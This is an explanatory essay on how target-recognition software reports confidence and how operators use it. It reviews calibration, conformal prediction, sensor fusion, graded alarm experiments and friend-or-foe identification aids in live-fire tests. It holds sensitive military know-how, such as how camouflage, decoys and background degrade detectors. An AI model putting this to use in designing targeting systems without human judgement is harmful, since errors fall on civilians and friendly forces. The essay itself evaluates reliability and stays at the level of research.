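The simplest fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the tank's score falls from 0.80 to 0.59, while the truck's rises to 0.26 and the personnel carrier's to 0.15. The labels stay in the same order, so temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong identification. It also offers no formal guarantee, and it improves the fit only on average, for images like those used to choose T.

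Some networks need their scores corrected downward and others upward. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, adapted three networks to sort aerial images into seven kinds of event, such as fires and floods. The best value of the temperature T lowered the top scores of one network and raised those of the other two. An operator who had learned to subtract ten points from every score would have made the scores of those two networks less accurate.

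*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) compared standard calibration methods on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles used as a benchmark since the 1990s. Temperature scaling worked most consistently. On a tenth of the data, a rival method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 or 0.06, depending on one setting. A buyer can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's ECE without knowing how the manufacturer chose the settings and which images it used to choose them.

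An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks. If three networks give an object 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for "tank", the average is 0.75, and their disagreement is a sign that the score may be unreliable. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), ensembles often had lower calibration errors on degraded driving images than mixtures of experts, which are single networks with specialised parts. But the mixtures tended to be better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. A variant that needs less computation compares one network's outputs for several altered copies of the same image, as in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025). Neither approach guarantees a reliable score, because networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake.

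Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It replaces the single label with a set of labels that should include the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Engineers take labelled images from outside the training set and, for each image, subtract the true label's score from one. Pourkamali-Anaraki used 261 such images, which makes the threshold for 90% the 236th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.88, every label that scores at least 0.12 goes into the set, so the T-72 would get "tank or truck". In the aerial tests, sets built for 90% coverage contained an average of 1.6 to 2.8 of the seven labels, depending on the network and the method. One image of a traffic accident in fiery light got both "fire" and "traffic collision".

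The guarantee requires new images to come from the same mix of conditions as the labelled ones, and it holds only on average across all images. If 98% of the vehicles on a road are trucks, software that always answers "truck" is right 98% of the time but misses every tank. The guarantee also applies to only one look at a time. A tracker might keep only the labels that appear in every set, but *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026) notes that the coverage promised for each set does not automatically extend to the labels they share. If each set had a 90% chance of containing the true label and the errors were independent, the true label would appear in all of five sets only 59% of the time.

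### Objects the software has never seen

Conformal sets can contain only labels that are on the list. Open-set recognition adds the answer "unknown". In the version set out in *Open Horizons* (2025), the software calculates how unfamiliar an image is and gives a label only if the result is below a threshold. Early methods treated a low top score as a sign of an unknown object, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that softmax does not ensure that unknown objects score low.

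In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested a better measure of unfamiliarity for the U.S. Navy and Air Force. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles with heavy noise added, then flagged any image that lay farther from the training images, in the network's internal representation, than 99% of those images lay from each other. This caught every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. It also flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without added noise, depending on the network, although the networks classified those images well. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images taken at similar angles, although the networks classified those less accurately. An "unfamiliar" warning can catch gross mismatches, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular vehicle label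 is wrong.

Training data can include a vehicle type but lack images of it from some viewing angles. In a 2005 review, the U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board wrote that recognition performance depends directly on how complete the stored database is. Shaya (2026) measured this for current networks in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the closest training images came from a viewing angle 15° steeper or shallower, 39% at a difference of 30°, and 26% at 45°.

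Networks did even worse when only some vehicle types lacked training images from an angle. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. At 60°, the networks recognised those ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. They labelled 89.5% of those images as one of the 30 fully covered types, compared with 75% for random guessing. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not report scores, so it does not show how high the wrong labels scored.

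### New places, bad weather and camouflage

A classifier can pass ordinary tests by recognising the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image, and a network trained on what remained still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73% of the time. On the newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy on full images fell from 97% in scenes like those in training to 23% in new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes to 31%. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background and scored 17% in new scenes, although which network does better depends on how researchers train them.

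Backgrounds change scores as well as labels. Zhang and Su cut people out of infrared images where they stood out poorly and pasted the same pixels into images where people stood out well. The detector's scores rose by an average of 0.15, after allowing for the effect of pasting. Moving people the other way lowered scores by 0.11. The sizes of these changes are rough because the tests used only 44 and 36 people, but a change of 0.15 could easily move a detection across a display threshold even though the person hasn't changed.

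Weather affects calibration much more in some designs than in others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that in tests on driving scenes, a widely used detector called Faster R-CNN had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. The YOLO family of detectors stayed well calibrated throughout. Cloud had a similar effect in *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), where several satellite mapping methods were overconfident about cloud-covered areas.

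Good calibration can also hide a drop in detection performance. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. An operator would see well-calibrated scores for the objects the detector found and no sign of those it no longer detected.

Camouflage hides the details that separate one vehicle type from another. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mean average precision, a 0–100 measure that combines correct labels with accurate boxes, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The figure was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multispectral covers, which change the surface more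 than the outline. These were close-up pictures in which a person could plainly see a vehicle. Adding training images with artificial camouflage raised the overall figure for camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Stein and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so the detector's confidence scores may have fallen with its accuracy or stayed high.

None of these tests included decoys. A good decoy looks like a tank, so a high score can mislead operators even when it correctly reflects the image. If the software cannot tell the two apart and half the tank-shaped objects in an area are decoys, an object that scores 0.95 has at most about a 48% chance of being a real tank. Engineers could correct for this only if they knew the share of decoys, which the enemy controls.

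Recalibrating on the spot is difficult because a unit that has moved to a new front lacks labelled images from the conditions there. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that temperature scaling and similar repairs assume such images are available. Operators learn slowly from experience for much the same reason.

### Combining evidence from several sensors

Many displays show one identity estimate built from several sensors. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) describes a U.S. Navy project in which networked ships pooled data from radar and from sensors that pick up radio and radar emissions. Under Bayes' rule, the probability after one report becomes the starting point for the next. This works if each report adds independent evidence.

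Suppose a ship has a 50% chance of being hostile, and an intercepted radar signal is four times as likely to come from a hostile ship as from a neutral one. The odds that the ship is hostile rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If three vessels relay that intercept and the software counts it as three independent reports, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%, without any new evidence. Successive video frames can inflate certainty the same way, because a shadow that makes a truck look like a tank may appear in every frame.

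The transferable belief model, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory method that Farrell describes, allows for other kinds of doubt. It can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. If a signal fits three types of ship equally well, a Bayesian system would normally give each a probability of one third, while this method can assign all the belief to "one of these three".

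The software also combines reports in two ways. When it has matched two reports to the same object with certainty, it looks for what they have in common and sets aside the contradictory part as conflict, or belief in something unlisted. When it cannot determine with certainty which report belongs to which object, it keeps both possibilities open.

In Farrell's example of two tracks that cross, with ship types added here, the first track starts at 0.9 warship and 0.1 freighter, and the second starts at the reverse. After the crossing, each track has 0.09 for warship, 0.09 for freighter and 0.82 for "one or the other", so the display can report the broader class "ship" rather than a guess at the type. If new evidence about the second track again favours freighter by 0.9 to 0.1, the belief assigned to that track becomes 0.82 freighter, 0.09 warship and 0.09 conflict.

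The allowance for conflict can be lost at the last step, when the method converts belief into ordinary probabilities to choose what to report. It does this by dividing by one minus the conflict. For the second ship the result is a harmless 90% for freighter, but in the earlier example of the two doctors, the 0.0001 for stroke becomes 100% again. The operator would need to see the 0.9999 of conflict beside that 100% to know that it is worthless. Even then the cause would be uncertain, since conflict can come from an unlisted type of object, a faulty sensor or a report attached to the wrong track.

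### When a language model says "very likely"

Language models can state their confidence in words. Researchers are building models that answer questions about radar images of vehicles, as in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). If such a model writes "very likely a T-72", the words "very likely" are generated text like the rest of the sentence. The model calculates a softmax over possible next words, which gives the probability of each word rather than the probability that the statement is true. The score for a single object can also be split between words such as "tank" and "T-72".

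In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), the raw confidence scores of a language-model system were mostly too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.325. Recalibrating the scores by learning a new value for each range made them less exaggerated and cut the ECE to 0.164. However, it barely improved a measure of how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, so they were hardly more useful for deciding which answers to check.

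Detectors that search for whatever the user types can also score the same object differently depending on the wording. In the plant images of *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), an object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. A military user might likewise get different scores by typing "tank" or "armoured vehicle". Few public tests measure how often military target identifications labelled "very likely" are correct, so an operator has little basis for translating the phrase into a probability.

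### What a display could honestly show

*An informative confidence metric for ATR* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2003) argued that every declaration by target recognition software needs a reliability estimate, and that the field had generally overlooked this. It proposed a measure that also covers competing hypotheses, and showed that seemingly similar systems can differ fundamentally in whether they can identify targets with high confidence. Requiring a reliability estimate is still reasonable, but a raw softmax or detector score does not meet that requirement. Such a score may help to decide which detections to examine first, but it should not be displayed as a percentage.

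Showing a percentage is defensible when testers have recently checked the scores on labelled images from the same sensor, at similar angles, in similar terrain and with a known base rate. Even then, the evidence usually supports only broad bands. The top bin in the table above had 78 correct detections out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 85%. The display should state the test conditions, for example "open desert, viewed from 15° to 30°, no camouflage or decoys". For a fused estimate, it should also show how many independent sources contributed and how much conflict remains between them.

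Where those conditions do not hold, a short list of possible labels is less misleading than a percentage, as long as it is shown without a guaranteed coverage rate. The software can still give some warnings that don't depend on the network's scores. Shaya suggests comparing the sensor's viewing angle with the angles in the training images for each candidate type, and referring the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The software can warn that "the nearest training images of this type are 45° away" using only records it already has, but those records cannot show that a crew has just covered its vehicle with branches.

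## Experiments comparing graded and yes-or-no alarms

A classifier's raw score can separate strong alerts from weak ones even if it should not be displayed as a percentage. A binary alarm has one threshold and two states, on and off. A likelihood alarm has two or more thresholds on the same score and gives each grade of alert its own colour, word or sound. Suppose the designers of the tank display keep their threshold of 0.75 and add another at 0.90. The tank that scored 0.80 then gets an amber box, and the tank that scored 0.99 gets a red one. The half-hidden tank that scored 0.74 still gets no box, because targets below the lowest threshold do not trigger an alert.

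Each grade has its own predictive value. On the roads where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are targets, the binary alarm produced 68 boxes, 19 of them correct. Suppose the extra threshold splits these into 17 red boxes, 12 of them correct (71%), and 51 amber boxes, 7 of them correct (14%). The software finds the same targets and makes the same mistakes as before, but the operator can now treat the two groups differently. The table below assumes that checking a box, for example by turning a camera on the vehicle, always shows whether the vehicle is a target.

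| Alarm | What the operator does | Checks | Targets acted on | Non-targets acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Accepts all 68 boxes | 0 | 19 | 49 |
| Binary | Checks all 68 boxes | 68 | 19 | 0 |
| Binary | Has time for 17 checks and picks boxes at random | 17 | about 5 | 0 |
| Graded | Accepts red boxes, checks amber ones | 51 | 19 | 5 |
| Graded | Checks red boxes, ignores amber ones | 17 | 12 | 0 |

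Checking only the amber boxes cuts the number of checks by a quarter but lets five mistakes through. That is a good trade-off if the accepted vehicles are reported to somebody who will look again, but a terrible one if they are fired on, since five of the 17 vehicles hit would not be targets. A weapon operator therefore has to check the red boxes too, and grading then helps mainly by showing which boxes to check first. With time for 17 checks, an operator who starts with the red boxes finds 12 targets, while one who picks boxes at random finds about five.

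### The cry-wolf effect

People who have had many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms, or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a name Breznitz used as the title of a 1983 book on false alarms. Designers make the effect more likely when they set a low threshold to avoid misses, because most alarms are then false when real events are rare. The radar warning that sailors silenced on their ship in 1987 was this kind of alarm.

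Grading might reduce the effect because top-grade alerts are wrong less often than binary ones. In the vehicle example, a binary box is wrong 72% of the time and a red box 29% of the time, so an operator has less reason to distrust red boxes. People may also forgive a false amber alert more easily, because the label "possibly a target" is not proved wrong when the vehicle turns out to be a bus.

A third argument is that an alarm should let people judge how much it matters before they turn their attention from what they are doing. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) takes this idea from Woods (1995). An operator steering a vehicle could finish the turn before looking at an amber alert, but look at a red one immediately.

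Du and colleagues' drone experiment with "Danger" alerts grew out of an earlier one that compared binary and likelihood alarms. Participants did much the same task with one type of alarm or the other, according to Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016). In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) measured trust repeatedly during the session. They concluded that a more transparent system "may mitigate" the cry-wolf effect, and that trust settles as people keep using the system. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because trust can rise without people finding more threats. Shah, one of the researchers, told Robohub that people need help to trust an imperfect system to the right degree, and that raising trust is the wrong goal.

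### Gains for busy people

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did an easy or hard continuous tracking task while making diagnostic decisions as a secondary task, with help from an automated monitor. The monitor gave either a binary alarm or a graded one with four levels: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". According to Colcombe, the graded alarm didn't change tracking performance but improved the diagnostic decisions when tracking was hard. The experiment had only four participants, so it is more useful as the source of the idea than as evidence for it.

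In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) gave 40 students two 20-minute simulated flights. The students kept a drifting circle centred and balanced the fuel in several tanks. An alarm sometimes signalled engine trouble, and the students could ignore it or acknowledge it to open a display of the engines' condition. The researchers varied the type of alarm and set the probability of a malfunction at 10% or 90%.

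When malfunctions were rare, accuracy in choosing which alarms to acknowledge was 0.77 with the likelihood alarm and 0.51 with the binary one. Acknowledging every alarm would score 0.50, so the binary group barely distinguished true alarms from false ones. They also varied far more in how readily they responded than the likelihood group did, apparently because each student had to decide how to treat an alarm that was usually wrong.

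When malfunctions were common, both groups scored 0.50 because nearly everybody acknowledged nearly every alarm. That was a sensible policy, and grading the alarms could do little to improve it. The same would be true on a road where half the vehicles are targets. Red boxes would be right 99% of the time and amber ones 89%, so few operators would treat them differently and the grades would be of little use.

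The fullest account of how people respond to each grade of alarm comes from the Berlin laboratory behind Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. In an experiment published in 2014, 60 people did sums to order chemicals while also deciding whether to repair containers of product, which an automatic inspector judged at a rate of one every eight seconds. The inspector issued 68 alerts for every 100 containers. In the binary version, all 68 were red alarms. In the graded version, 16 were red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 were amber warnings that the product was "possibly" faulty.

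Among the half of participants who had no way to check an alert, those with the binary alarm repaired the container after about two thirds of the alerts. Those with the graded alarm did so after 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, and they made fewer wrong decisions. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber alerts, which were less likely to signal a real fault.

The other half could click to see a picture that settled the question. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the amber alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and accepted the other red ones without checking. This came to about 54 checks per 100 containers with the graded alarm, compared with 63 with the binary one. Decisions were equally good with either alarm because the picture removed all doubt.

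People with the graded alarm also completed more orders, whether or not they could check, which suggests that grading freed some time in both conditions. The researchers concluded that checking slowed the ordering task only for people with the binary alarm, but their statistical test found no reliable difference between the two alarms in how much checking slowed people.

People trusted the graded alarm more on average, but among those who could check alerts, trust in it fell during the session while trust in the binary alarm rose slightly. The researchers suggest that people with the graded alarm checked mostly amber alerts, and so mostly saw cases where the inspector was wrong. An operator who checked only the amber boxes in the vehicle example would find 14% of them correct and might conclude that the software was worse than it is. Also showing the operator the results for red boxes, when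 they are known, would correct that impression.

### When the evidence is already in view

Colcombe found much less benefit in four experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots watched a map of nearby aircraft and had to pick out any that would come within three nautical miles, while either holding a drifting cursor in place or doing arithmetic on headings, altitudes and airspeeds. The binary alert turned a dangerous aircraft red or announced "conflict". The graded version added an amber alert, or the word "traffic", for aircraft whose predicted path came close to the three-mile limit.

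Colcombe expected the pilots to deal with amber alerts later and so do better on their other task. They did respond to amber alerts roughly three to four seconds later than to red ones. Part of that delay could have come from the amber cases being harder to judge, but in two of the experiments the pilots also responded about three seconds later to amber alerts than to binary alerts for the same aircraft.

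The delay did not improve the pilots' tracking or arithmetic when an amber alert sounded, and in one experiment their tracking was slightly worse overall with the graded alarm. Grading had no general effect on how accurately they spotted conflicts, but in the two arithmetic experiments it slowed their responses by more than a second on average.

The thesis also tested whether grading would make up for a low threshold. Colcombe's abstract reports that more false alarms made people worse at the other task and that grading did not prevent this, but the detailed results show pilots doing better on both tasks with the low threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports the same improvement, but it is the published version of this work, not separate evidence. Pilots were about a second slower with the low threshold, mainly when the alarm was graded. Grading therefore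 did not prevent the slowing and may have added to it, though the comparison is between two small, separate groups of pilots.

The Berlin researchers objected that Colcombe's amber alert was not a likelihood alarm because it showed how close an aircraft would come. The objection has some force, since amber described a milder situation as well as a less certain one, and a pilot could have responded slowly for either reason. A targeting display could cause the same confusion if crews took amber to mean "less dangerous" when the designer meant "less certain".

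Colcombe's own explanation seems more important. The pilots could see the aircraft on the map the whole time and judge the danger for themselves, and a grade adds less when the evidence is on the screen and easy to read. In Clark and Bustamante's flights and in the Berlin plant, people either had no further evidence or had to spend time getting it, so the grade was the best information they had when they chose what to do.

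Graded displays were also disappointing in other tests where people looked directly at the evidence. Du and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely each return was to be a target, but did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise. An exception is a search task by St. John and Manes (2002), in which people with six grades did better than people with a binary aid. Participants had to hold the mouse over a place for a second to see it clearly, so they could use the grades to choose where to look.

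The most recent comparison, Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), even found harm. Students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. The binary aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded one could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe". Each student used both types of aid, with an accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90%.

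With the 90% aid, students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.87 when they got graded messages, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better if they had always followed it. With binary messages, they did slightly better than the aid alone. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable systems and binary alarms suit more reliable ones.

The evidence for that rule is thin. Zhou analysed 18 students, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have produced the drop. Such a large loss is surprising because at 90% reliability only 16 of every 100 images carried one of the two extra messages. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, yet the average student with the graded alarm at 90% reliability had lower sensitivity than the aid. Performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability,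 so the performance data do not show that grading helped when the aid was poor. The students who had the 70% aid said in interviews that they wanted the extra information.

### How many grades

In 2019 the Berlin laboratory compared four alarms in the same simulated plant, with 15 students using each. One binary alarm had a low threshold, and 43% of its alerts were correct. A stricter binary alarm was correct 69% of the time but missed more faults. The three-stage alarm had red alerts that were correct 88% of the time and warnings that were correct 29% of the time. The four-stage alarm split those warnings into amber ones, which were correct half the time, and yellow ones, which were correct 18% of the time. The students could not check the alerts, and they learned these figures after 100 practice decisions.

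People performed best with the strict binary alarm. They had the highest sensitivity and missed the fewest faults, although the alarm itself missed more faults than any of the others. They seem to have followed its advice every time. People with the low-threshold alarm ignored so many alerts that they missed more faults than the strict alarm itself did. The four-stage alarm came second and led to significantly higher sensitivity than the low-threshold alarm, but the three-stage alarm did not. None of the alarms affected the ordering task, unlike in 2014.

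Many people using the four-stage alarm merged its stages and treated it somewhat like the strict binary one. Ten of the 14 whose data the researchers analysed ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and half treated amber warnings just like red alarms.

This merging was close to the best policy available, although it may look like a failure to use the information. Participants could only repair a container or leave it, and they lost two points for a mistake of either kind. With equal penalties, the threshold for acting is 50%, so the best policy was to repair on red, leave yellow alone and do either on amber. A person with only two possible actions has to sort the grades into two groups, however many grades the display has.

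Equal penalties for missed faults and needless repairs also explain much of the strict alarm's advantage. The published percentages imply that obeying every low-threshold alert would have led to about 39 mistakes per 100 containers, nearly all of them needless repairs. Ignoring the alarm would have led to 30, and obeying the strict alarm to 18, of which eight were missed faults. But if a missed fault were more than four or five times as bad as a needless repair, obeying every low-threshold alert would have been better. The experiment shows that people readily follow an alarm whose threshold suits the stakes, but not that strict thresholds are best when a miss could sink a ship.

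A better reason to have several grades is that a crew's choices and stakes change. An operator who can act on an alert, check it or ignore it can use three grades. If the operator may engage freely one day but needs positive identification the next, they can switch from acting on amber alerts to checking them, without anyone resetting the software. A binary alarm with a strict threshold would discard the amber alerts on both days.

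Evidence that more than four grades help is weak. Shurtleff (1991) had people identify polygons as friends or foes with a binary aid or with one that had four, six or eight grades. Four and eight grades were better than the binary aid, but the graded aids did not differ reliably. However, the Berlin group found four stages better than three in another experiment with slightly different thresholds, which suggests that the placement of thresholds may matter as much as their number.

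*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) directly tested the effect of where the thresholds are set. In it, 115 students looked for an abnormal shape among five simulated cells. A binary aid gave a verdict every time and was right 84% of the time. Three graded aids withheld their verdict when the evidence was unclear. The one that gave verdicts most often did so in 82% of cases and was right in 90% of those, while the one that gave them least often did so in 47% of cases and was right in 96% of those.

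Together, the aids improved on unaided performance, but the graded aids were not significantly better than the binary one, and no threshold setting was best. A cautious aid's verdicts can be trusted more, but it leaves the person to judge the hardest cases without help. Its neutral message also doesn't show which way the evidence leans, as a "possible target" grade would. For this reason, Swanson suggests that a reliable binary aid may be preferable under severe time pressure.

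Swanson also describes a 2009 experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante in which grading improved decisions when the alarm was prone to false alarms. When it was prone to misses, people relied on it less and grading did not help. This fits the Berlin results. Grading helps people pick out the false alarms that a low threshold lets through, and a higher threshold produces fewer of them.

### Real targets in the low grade

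It is natural for a crew to ignore amber boxes, because they are usually wrong. In the vehicle example, the crew would then miss seven of the 20 targets, plus the one the software never boxed. That is 40% of the targets, compared with 5% if the crew checked every box. Saving attention in this way can defeat the purpose of a low threshold, which is to miss fewer targets.

Low-grade targets are also unlikely to be a random sample. The detector of people in infrared drone images gave the same person a lower score when they stood out less against the background. If the same is true of vehicles, amber boxes will contain a disproportionate number of distant, partly hidden or well-camouflaged targets. A crew that learns to dismiss amber would then be dismissing the enemies who try hardest to hide. These experiments could not test for this, because real events in the low grade were no more dangerous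 or skilful than those in the high grade.

How often amber boxes are right also depends on the base rate. If only two of the 1,000 vehicles were targets instead of 20, red boxes would be right about 19% of the time and amber ones about 1.5% of the time. Almost any busy person would then ignore amber. It would be better to send the amber boxes to an analyst who has time, or have a drone automatically take another picture, than to leave them on a gunner's screen.

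Some designs also grade the cases in which a binary alarm would stay silent. One of the messages that Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz used covered such cases. In Zhou's settings for the 90% aid, "Possible safe" covered nine images in 100, two of which contained a forbidden item, and "Safe" covered 57, one of which did. A binary aid would have called all 66 safe. An operator could quickly check the nine doubtful images and catch two of the three misses. This is attractive for targeting, but it only works if the software produces few doubtful cases, and Zhou's 70% aid labelled 35 images in 100 "Possible safe".

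### From students to weapon crews

The finding most likely to carry over to weapon operators is that people respond differently to different grades of alarm. In both the Berlin plant and Colcombe's cockpit, they responded more readily or faster to the high grade. Responding this way takes no special skill, and the finding fits Schuler's pooled results on predictive value. Manual tracking is also a fair stand-in for some of a crew's workload, because someone steering or flying has little attention left for a display.

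The size of the benefit is much harder to generalise to crews in the field. The Berlin participants practised on 60 or 100 containers with a tone after every mistake, so they knew how far to trust an amber alarm before the test began. Crews seldom get such feedback in the field.

Checking was also unrealistically reliable in the Berlin experiment. Participants could settle every case by glancing at a picture with 15 or 16 marks, but an operator who looks more closely at a vehicle six pixels wide may still be unsure what it is. In a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, the extra information left at least 12% uncertainty. People with a binary alarm still benefited from the extra information, but people with a likelihood alarm did not. The Berlin researchers suggest that the second group may already have learned enough from the grade to choose a response. When the targets are people, the most serious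 mistake would be for a crew to stop looking because the box is red.

The stakes in these experiments were smaller than in targeting, and of a different kind. Participants lost two points for a wrong repair, the same as for a missed fault. Du and colleagues' drone photographs contained either a threat or nobody, so participants never had to decide whether a person was a friend or an enemy. Shurtleff's polygons did belong to friendly or enemy sides, but identifying a polygon is unlike identifying a real target under fire. A high confidence grade for "tank" would not show whose tank it was, and a bright red box might make operators more likely to forget to check.

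How much a crew would gain from a graded alarm probably depends on whether it already has the evidence in view. An infantry squad that receives detections from a drone is in much the same position as Clark and Bustamante's students, busy with something else and needing to open another picture to learn more. A grade can help the squad choose which picture to open first. Air defence operators who watch symbols instead of images also have little besides the grade to judge by at first glance. A gunner who already has the vehicle in the sight is closer to Colcombe's pilots, who had the evidence in view and a few seconds to judge it. A graded box is useful to that gunner mainly when there are more boxes than there is time to look at.

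## Simulated shooting with friend-identification aids

A high-confidence box around a tank does not show whether the tank is friendly. Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the National Academies' *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005). *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) recounts that crews in that war marked their vehicles with orange panels and infrared lights, but dust and smoke hid the panels and enemy troops could see some of the lights. Engineers then adapted a method from aircraft, in which a friendly target automatically answers a coded query with a coded reply.

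Brenner and Sherman (1998), in *Three combat ID systems for the dismounted soldier*, describe a version for soldiers on foot. It adds a laser and a radio receiver to the rifle, and four laser detectors and a radio transmitter to the helmet. The soldier aims at a figure and triggers the laser. If the figure wears a working helmet set (a transponder), the set replies by radio and the shooter gets the answer "friend". If no valid reply arrives, the answer is "unknown".

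### What "unknown" means

The aid returns "unknown" for an enemy fighter, a farmer, an ally whose army never bought the equipment, or a friend with a flat battery. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, points out that the aid cannot recommend shooting because it never positively identifies an enemy. An earlier estimate put the hardware's reliability near 99%, but Kogler expected it to be lower in the field, where sets get damaged or lose power and some friends have no set.

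Suppose a soldier checks everyone in an area that holds E enemies, C civilians and F friends, and that a share r of the friends have a transponder that replies. Then

chance that an "unknown" is hostile = E / [E + C + F(1 − r)].

The table applies this to three groups of 100 people.

| People present | r = 60% | r = 90% | r = 99% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 71% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
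| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 22% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| 10 enemies, 40 friends, 50 civilians | 13% | 16% | 17% | 17% |

When friends greatly outnumber enemies, a target marked "unknown" is almost as likely to be a friend as an enemy, even if the transponders are 90% reliable. Where civilians are present, more reliable transponders hardly help, because civilians don't carry them and so never reply.

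A "friend" answer is much stronger evidence than no answer, as long as the enemy cannot forge it. Armies encrypt the signals and change the codes to prevent forgery. With the vehicle detector, whose boxes were 28% correct, the trustworthy signal was instead the absence of a box. A soldier used to one kind of aid could easily misread the other.

### Students with slides, soldiers with rifles

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of military terrain, some with a camouflaged soldier in them. The students had to say whether a soldier was there, with advice from an automated detector that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. According to Kogler, the students over-relied on the detector more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was often wrong, and its accuracy made little difference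 to them.

That is a warning about reliance in general, and it applies only indirectly to friendly fire because the students never had to tell friend from enemy. The researchers called for a more realistic and stressful test.

Kogler ran a live-fire study with 12 military police soldiers, who shot at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Friendly targets wore standard US camouflage and enemy targets wore a striped pattern. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless a bullet hit it first. The soldiers pressed a switch on the rifle to query a target and heard "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" in a headset. They wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and they shot with no aid, with a perfect aid, and with one that recognised only three of every five friends. They learned which aid they had before each round of ten enemy and five friendly targets.

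Each soldier completed one round in each of the nine conditions, so each condition had 60 friendly targets in all. The table shows how many of them the soldiers shot at.

| Light through goggles | No aid | 60% aid | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

The soldiers failed to engage about one enemy in ten whichever aid they had, so the aids did not protect friends by making them hold fire on everyone. With the darkest goggles, sensitivity (d′) calculated from the pooled counts was about 0.6 without an aid and 1.8 with the 60% aid.

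The 60% aid seems to have protected only the friends it recognised. It answered "unknown" for 24 of the 60 friends in each condition. No soldier using it shot at more than two friends in a round, which is consistent with everyone sparing the friends it recognised. If so, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot at 17 of the 24 unrecognised friends (71%), compared with 68% of all friends without an aid. The corresponding figures were 50% and 37% in the middle goggles, and 38% and 33% in the clearest.

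It may even have put those others in slightly more danger, but the numbers are too small to tell. Kogler attributes the friendly-fire errors in dim light to over-reliance on a faulty aid. The soldiers reported relying more on the aid as the goggles got darker, and they did not report relying significantly less on the 60% aid than on the perfect one. But even without an aid, they shot at many more friends when wearing the darkest goggles, so poor vision could explain most of the increase.

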